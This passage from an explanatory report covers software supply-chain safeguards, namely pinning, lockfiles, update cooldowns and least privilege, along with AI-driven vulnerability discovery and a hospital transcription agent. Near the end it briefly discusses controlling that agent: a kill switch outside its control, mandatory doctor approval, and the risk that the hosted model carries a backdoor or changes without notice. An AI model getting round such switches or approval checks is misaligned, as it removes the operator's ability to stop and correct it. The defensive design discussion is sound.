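| Fixed versions | Unplanned changes to components the operator holds | Manual updating | A hosted service changes anyway |
| Waiting before updates | Bad releases that others catch quickly | Later repairs | Malicious code lies dormant for longer than the wait |
| Least privilege | Actions outside a component's permissions | Working out what each component needs | The component misuses a permission it does need |
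| Isolation | Spread from one component to others | Speed and convenience | Somebody leaves a connection open |
| Staged rollout | Early, visible faults reaching everyone | Slower releases and two versions to support | The fault appears later, or only under heavy load |
| Circuit breaker | Repeated calls to a failing service | Some requests that would have succeeded | The service returns wrong answers that look normal |
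| Second supplier | Loss of a single company's service | Twice the testing and contracts | Both suppliers share an upstream service |
| Manual fallback | Complete loss of the task | Staff time and regular practice | Staff have lost the skill or have too much work |
| Fewer dependencies | Faults in the parts removed | Writing the code or dropping the feature | The replacement has faults of its own |

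Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions their job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out as a design principle in 1975. The app's summariser needs today's recording but not ten years of patient records. If it misbehaves for any reason, it can leak only what it could read. Isolation goes further by putting a component on a machine or in a protected area with no route to the rest of the system. Both protect against faults nobody has thought of, provided someone checks that the barrier exists. Nobody had checked this in the agent tests that reached real companies.

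A staged rollout sends a new version to a few users first, but it can miss rare faults. If a fault spoils one summary in 1,000 and the first stage produces 500 summaries, there is a 61% chance that none will show it. With 3,000 summaries, the chance falls to about 5%. Someone also has to recognise the fault when it appears.

A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing. For example, a medical app might stop calling its transcription service after five failures in a row, wait 30 seconds, and send one trial request. While the failures continue, the service gets one request every 30 seconds instead of constant retries, and the app can immediately show doctors that transcription is unavailable.

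A second supplier helps only if the app can use it. Prompts written for one language model may work badly with another, so the developer has to test both models and ideally send each some real work every day.

The main problem with manual fallback is that people get out of practice. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), automation takes away the routine work that keeps people skilled, then leaves them to do the task when something has gone wrong and they need those skills most. A hospital that relies on doctors to write notes during an outage should have them practise beforehand. Removing a dependency avoids the need for a fallback. This makes sense for an 11-line package like left-pad, but a developer who replaces a well-tested encryption library with her own code will probably make things worse.

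### Do fixed versions make software safer?

Security specialists often recommend pinning packages to exact versions. A survey of experts and developers that He and colleagues cite ranked pinning among the three most useful safeguards relative to the resources they require. He and colleagues tested the advice by simulating a year of updates for their 20,000 npm packages and GitHub projects, with and without pinning every direct dependency. The simulation assumed no manual updates.

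| Average per project | Original constraints | All direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Links that accept new releases automatically | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

Pinning dependencies to fixed versions closed only about 1% of the links through which a malicious update could arrive, because most links are between other people's packages. In projects with more than about 498 dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub projects, pinning increased the number of open links.

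This happens because npm can install two versions of the same package. Suppose the developer uses package C directly and accepts version 3.0.5 or later, while B needs at least 3.1.0. npm installs one copy, 3.1.4, for both. If she pins C at 3.0.5, npm has to install that version for her and 3.1.4 for B. Each copy can bring its own dependencies that still accept new releases. In package systems that don't allow duplicates, pinning would more often cause a conflict.

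In *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025) studied npm, PyPI and Cargo, Rust's package system. Dependencies were least likely to become outdated when developers accepted any later version, and least likely to become vulnerable when they accepted updates only up to the next major version. The study supports the finding that pinning leaves known flaws in place, but it does not measure exposure to malicious updates.

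Pinning a package does protect against bad releases of that package, and users who had pinned LiteLLM escaped its malicious releases. But it does little about hundreds of other packages. For applications, He and colleagues recommend a lockfile, which also covers indirect dependencies, though the application's owner must still install fixes. Only 44.21% of the GitHub projects they studied had stored a lockfile with their code.

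Package maintainers could do more by acting together. In another simulation by He and colleagues, the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen npm packages pinned their dependencies and checked every update. The average spread of an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages fell by about 30%. If npm let maintainers pass their packages' whole lockfiles on to users, the average spread would fall by about 76%. These figures are optimistic, because He and colleagues assumed that the 100 maintainers reviewed updates immediately and never missed a malicious one.

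Fixed versions matter for agent skills too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill may fetch a dependency each time it runs, so the code it runs next month may differ from the code reviewed at installation. Pinning and lockfiles would prevent this with almost no effort from the author, but Li and colleagues note that authors publish skills without the lockfiles common in older package systems.

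### Seven days of waiting

The developer can also keep updating, but only to releases that have been public for some time, such as seven days. If an attacker publishes a malicious version of package C at noon on Monday and the registry removes it an hour later, she never installs it. But if E's maintainers publish a repair for a serious flaw the same day, her app keeps the flaw for seven days longer than it would have without the wait, and everyone who reads the announcement knows about it.

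Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose she installs 1,000 updates a year, and one in 20,000 is a malicious release that the wait would avoid. That is 0.05 compromises avoided a year. Suppose 20 of the updates repair known flaws, and each flaw has a 0.1% chance of being the way in for an attacker during the extra week. That adds 0.02 compromises. If both kinds do equal damage, waiting is better. If the chance of an attack during the week is 0.5%, waiting adds 0.1 compromises and is worse. (All these rates are invented.)

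The evidence on malicious releases favours waiting before installing new versions. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a review of ten attacks, in eight of which the malicious release was available for less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on npm packages with more than two billion weekly downloads, in which the malicious versions were available for about two hours. Even a one-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases on PyPI. But such reviews can include only discovered attacks, so they probably underestimate how long attacks last. The first malicious release of xz-utils was public for at least four weeks, so a seven-day wait would not have stopped it.

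Waiting is becoming riskier. Rapid7, a security company, measured the time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. The median fell from 8.5 days to five, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. More than half of the flaws in that sample would therefore have reached the list before a seven-day wait ended. Most known flaws never reach the list, so these figures don't measure the risk from an average flaw.

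The obvious compromise is to delay routine updates but not security fixes. In July 2026, GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* that Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, would wait three days by default but propose security updates immediately. Waiting had previously been optional. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had chosen to wait, usually for seven days.

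An exemption works only if the tool can identify which releases fix security flaws. Maintainers sometimes publish such a fix without a security notice, and the tool then delays it like any other update. In *on dependency cooldowns*, the practitioner insanitybit (2025) also objects that cooldowns make users wait longer for ordinary bug fixes, and doubts that waiting is effective.

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects on moral grounds that people who wait rely on others to install the release first and get hurt, and that if everybody waited, nobody would discover the attack. That second point is only partly true, because security firms scan new releases without installing them in products, and they caught LiteLLM's October release within minutes. In March, though, the first person known to notice was a user whose computer had already run the malware.

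Paterson proposes that the registry hold every release for a few days before anyone can install it. Scanners could examine the release during that time, and the maintainers would be notified, so they could spot a release that none of them had made. The delay would also protect people who bypass their project's own waiting period by installing a package by hand. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds most packages for two to ten days before moving them to its testing edition. The registry would need people to decide which urgent fixes could skip the wait.

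### AI that looks for flaws in open-source code

AI models can now search public code for flaws much faster than people can. In 2026 Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, to search open-source projects in a programme called Project Glasswing. By late May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *glasswing initial update*. People, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

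Far fewer had led to repairs. The table's May figures come from Openwall (2026), which quoted Anthropic's public tracker, and its November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6.1%) | 629 (12.4%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

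Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws repaired doubled. The true number of repairs may be higher, because maintainers may fix a flaw without telling Anthropic. Nine of the 97 repairs in May had no public security notice, so a tool that waives its waiting period only for announced repairs would have delayed those nine.

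Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches in the early data strange and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic now publishes details once a finding's disclosure period ends. About five months into the project, *anthropic glasswing receipts*, an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. A withdrawn finding was not necessarily false, but the number of withdrawals is a reason not to treat every report as a confirmed flaw.

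Maintainers have limited time to examine security reports. Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, written from inside the project, says that a little over 400 reports in a year led to 43 published vulnerabilities. The engineers also had to investigate the other reports, and proving a flaw harmless can take longer than confirming a dangerous one.

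Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026 because many of the AI-written ones were worthless. By October he had a different complaint. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes reports that are mostly good but take hours or days each to assess. Different people send duplicates because they run the same tools, and few include a fix, although the fix is usually quick once he understands the problem. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, made a similar complaint and asked people to send a patch with their report (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026).

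Better filtering of AI bug reports helps maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* lists at least five industry efforts that promised to help maintainers. An AI-written fix still needs a reviewer because it is another contribution from outside the project, and a maintainer who accepts hundreds of fixes without understanding them adds to the code that nobody has checked.

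Even a correct repair takes time to reach users. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Tuskira that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and the installation of its repair in a large organisation. Part of that time goes on testing, because a repair that checks input more strictly can reject data that a customer's system has always sent. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in May to prepare for a "patch wave". An operator who waits a week before installing every update, including repairs, will find it harder to keep up with such a wave.

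This kind of search also needs readable code, so outsiders can use it on the open-source packages around a language model but not on the model's weights or a provider's private code.

### What one operator can guarantee

Suppose the developer runs the agent version of the transcription app for a hospital. The app uses a hosted language model and has access only to the laboratory, the pharmacy and the hospital calendar. She installs packages from a lockfile, waits seven days before installing ordinary updates, and installs announced security fixes as soon as they pass her tests. The model drafts summaries, letters and bookings, and a doctor approves them.

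| What she can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on | What she still can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Her packages change only when she updates them | A lockfile, and no component that fetches code while running | That those packages have no flaws |
| The agent contacts only the model's provider and the three approved services | A network rule that she has tested | That the services return correct information |
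| Nothing goes to a patient without a doctor's approval | Ordinary code that enforces the rule, whatever the model writes | That the doctor reads the draft carefully |
| Each summary includes the prescriptions issued at the visit | A program that compares the two | That the summary includes everything else that matters |
| She can stop the agent at any time | A switch outside the agent's control | That she can undo what it has already done |
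| Doctors can work without it | Regular practice and enough staff | That they will work as quickly |

The guarantees depend on parts she controls and can test, so she doesn't need to understand the language model. She cannot guarantee that the model will behave next month as it does today, that it contains no backdoor, or that its provider will tell her about a change. Monthly tests may reveal a change, but only after it has happened.

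She should not rely too heavily on the doctors' approval. Suppose the app produces 40,000 summaries a year, one in 200 contains a serious error, and doctors catch 90% of these errors. That leaves 20 of the 200 errors uncaught. Then the provider improves the model, and only one summary in 500 has a serious error. Doctors who rarely see a mistake may start to skim. If they now catch 70%, they miss 24 of the 80 errors, more than before the improvement. She can measure the actual catch rate by putting known errors in summaries of made-up visits and asking doctors to review them.
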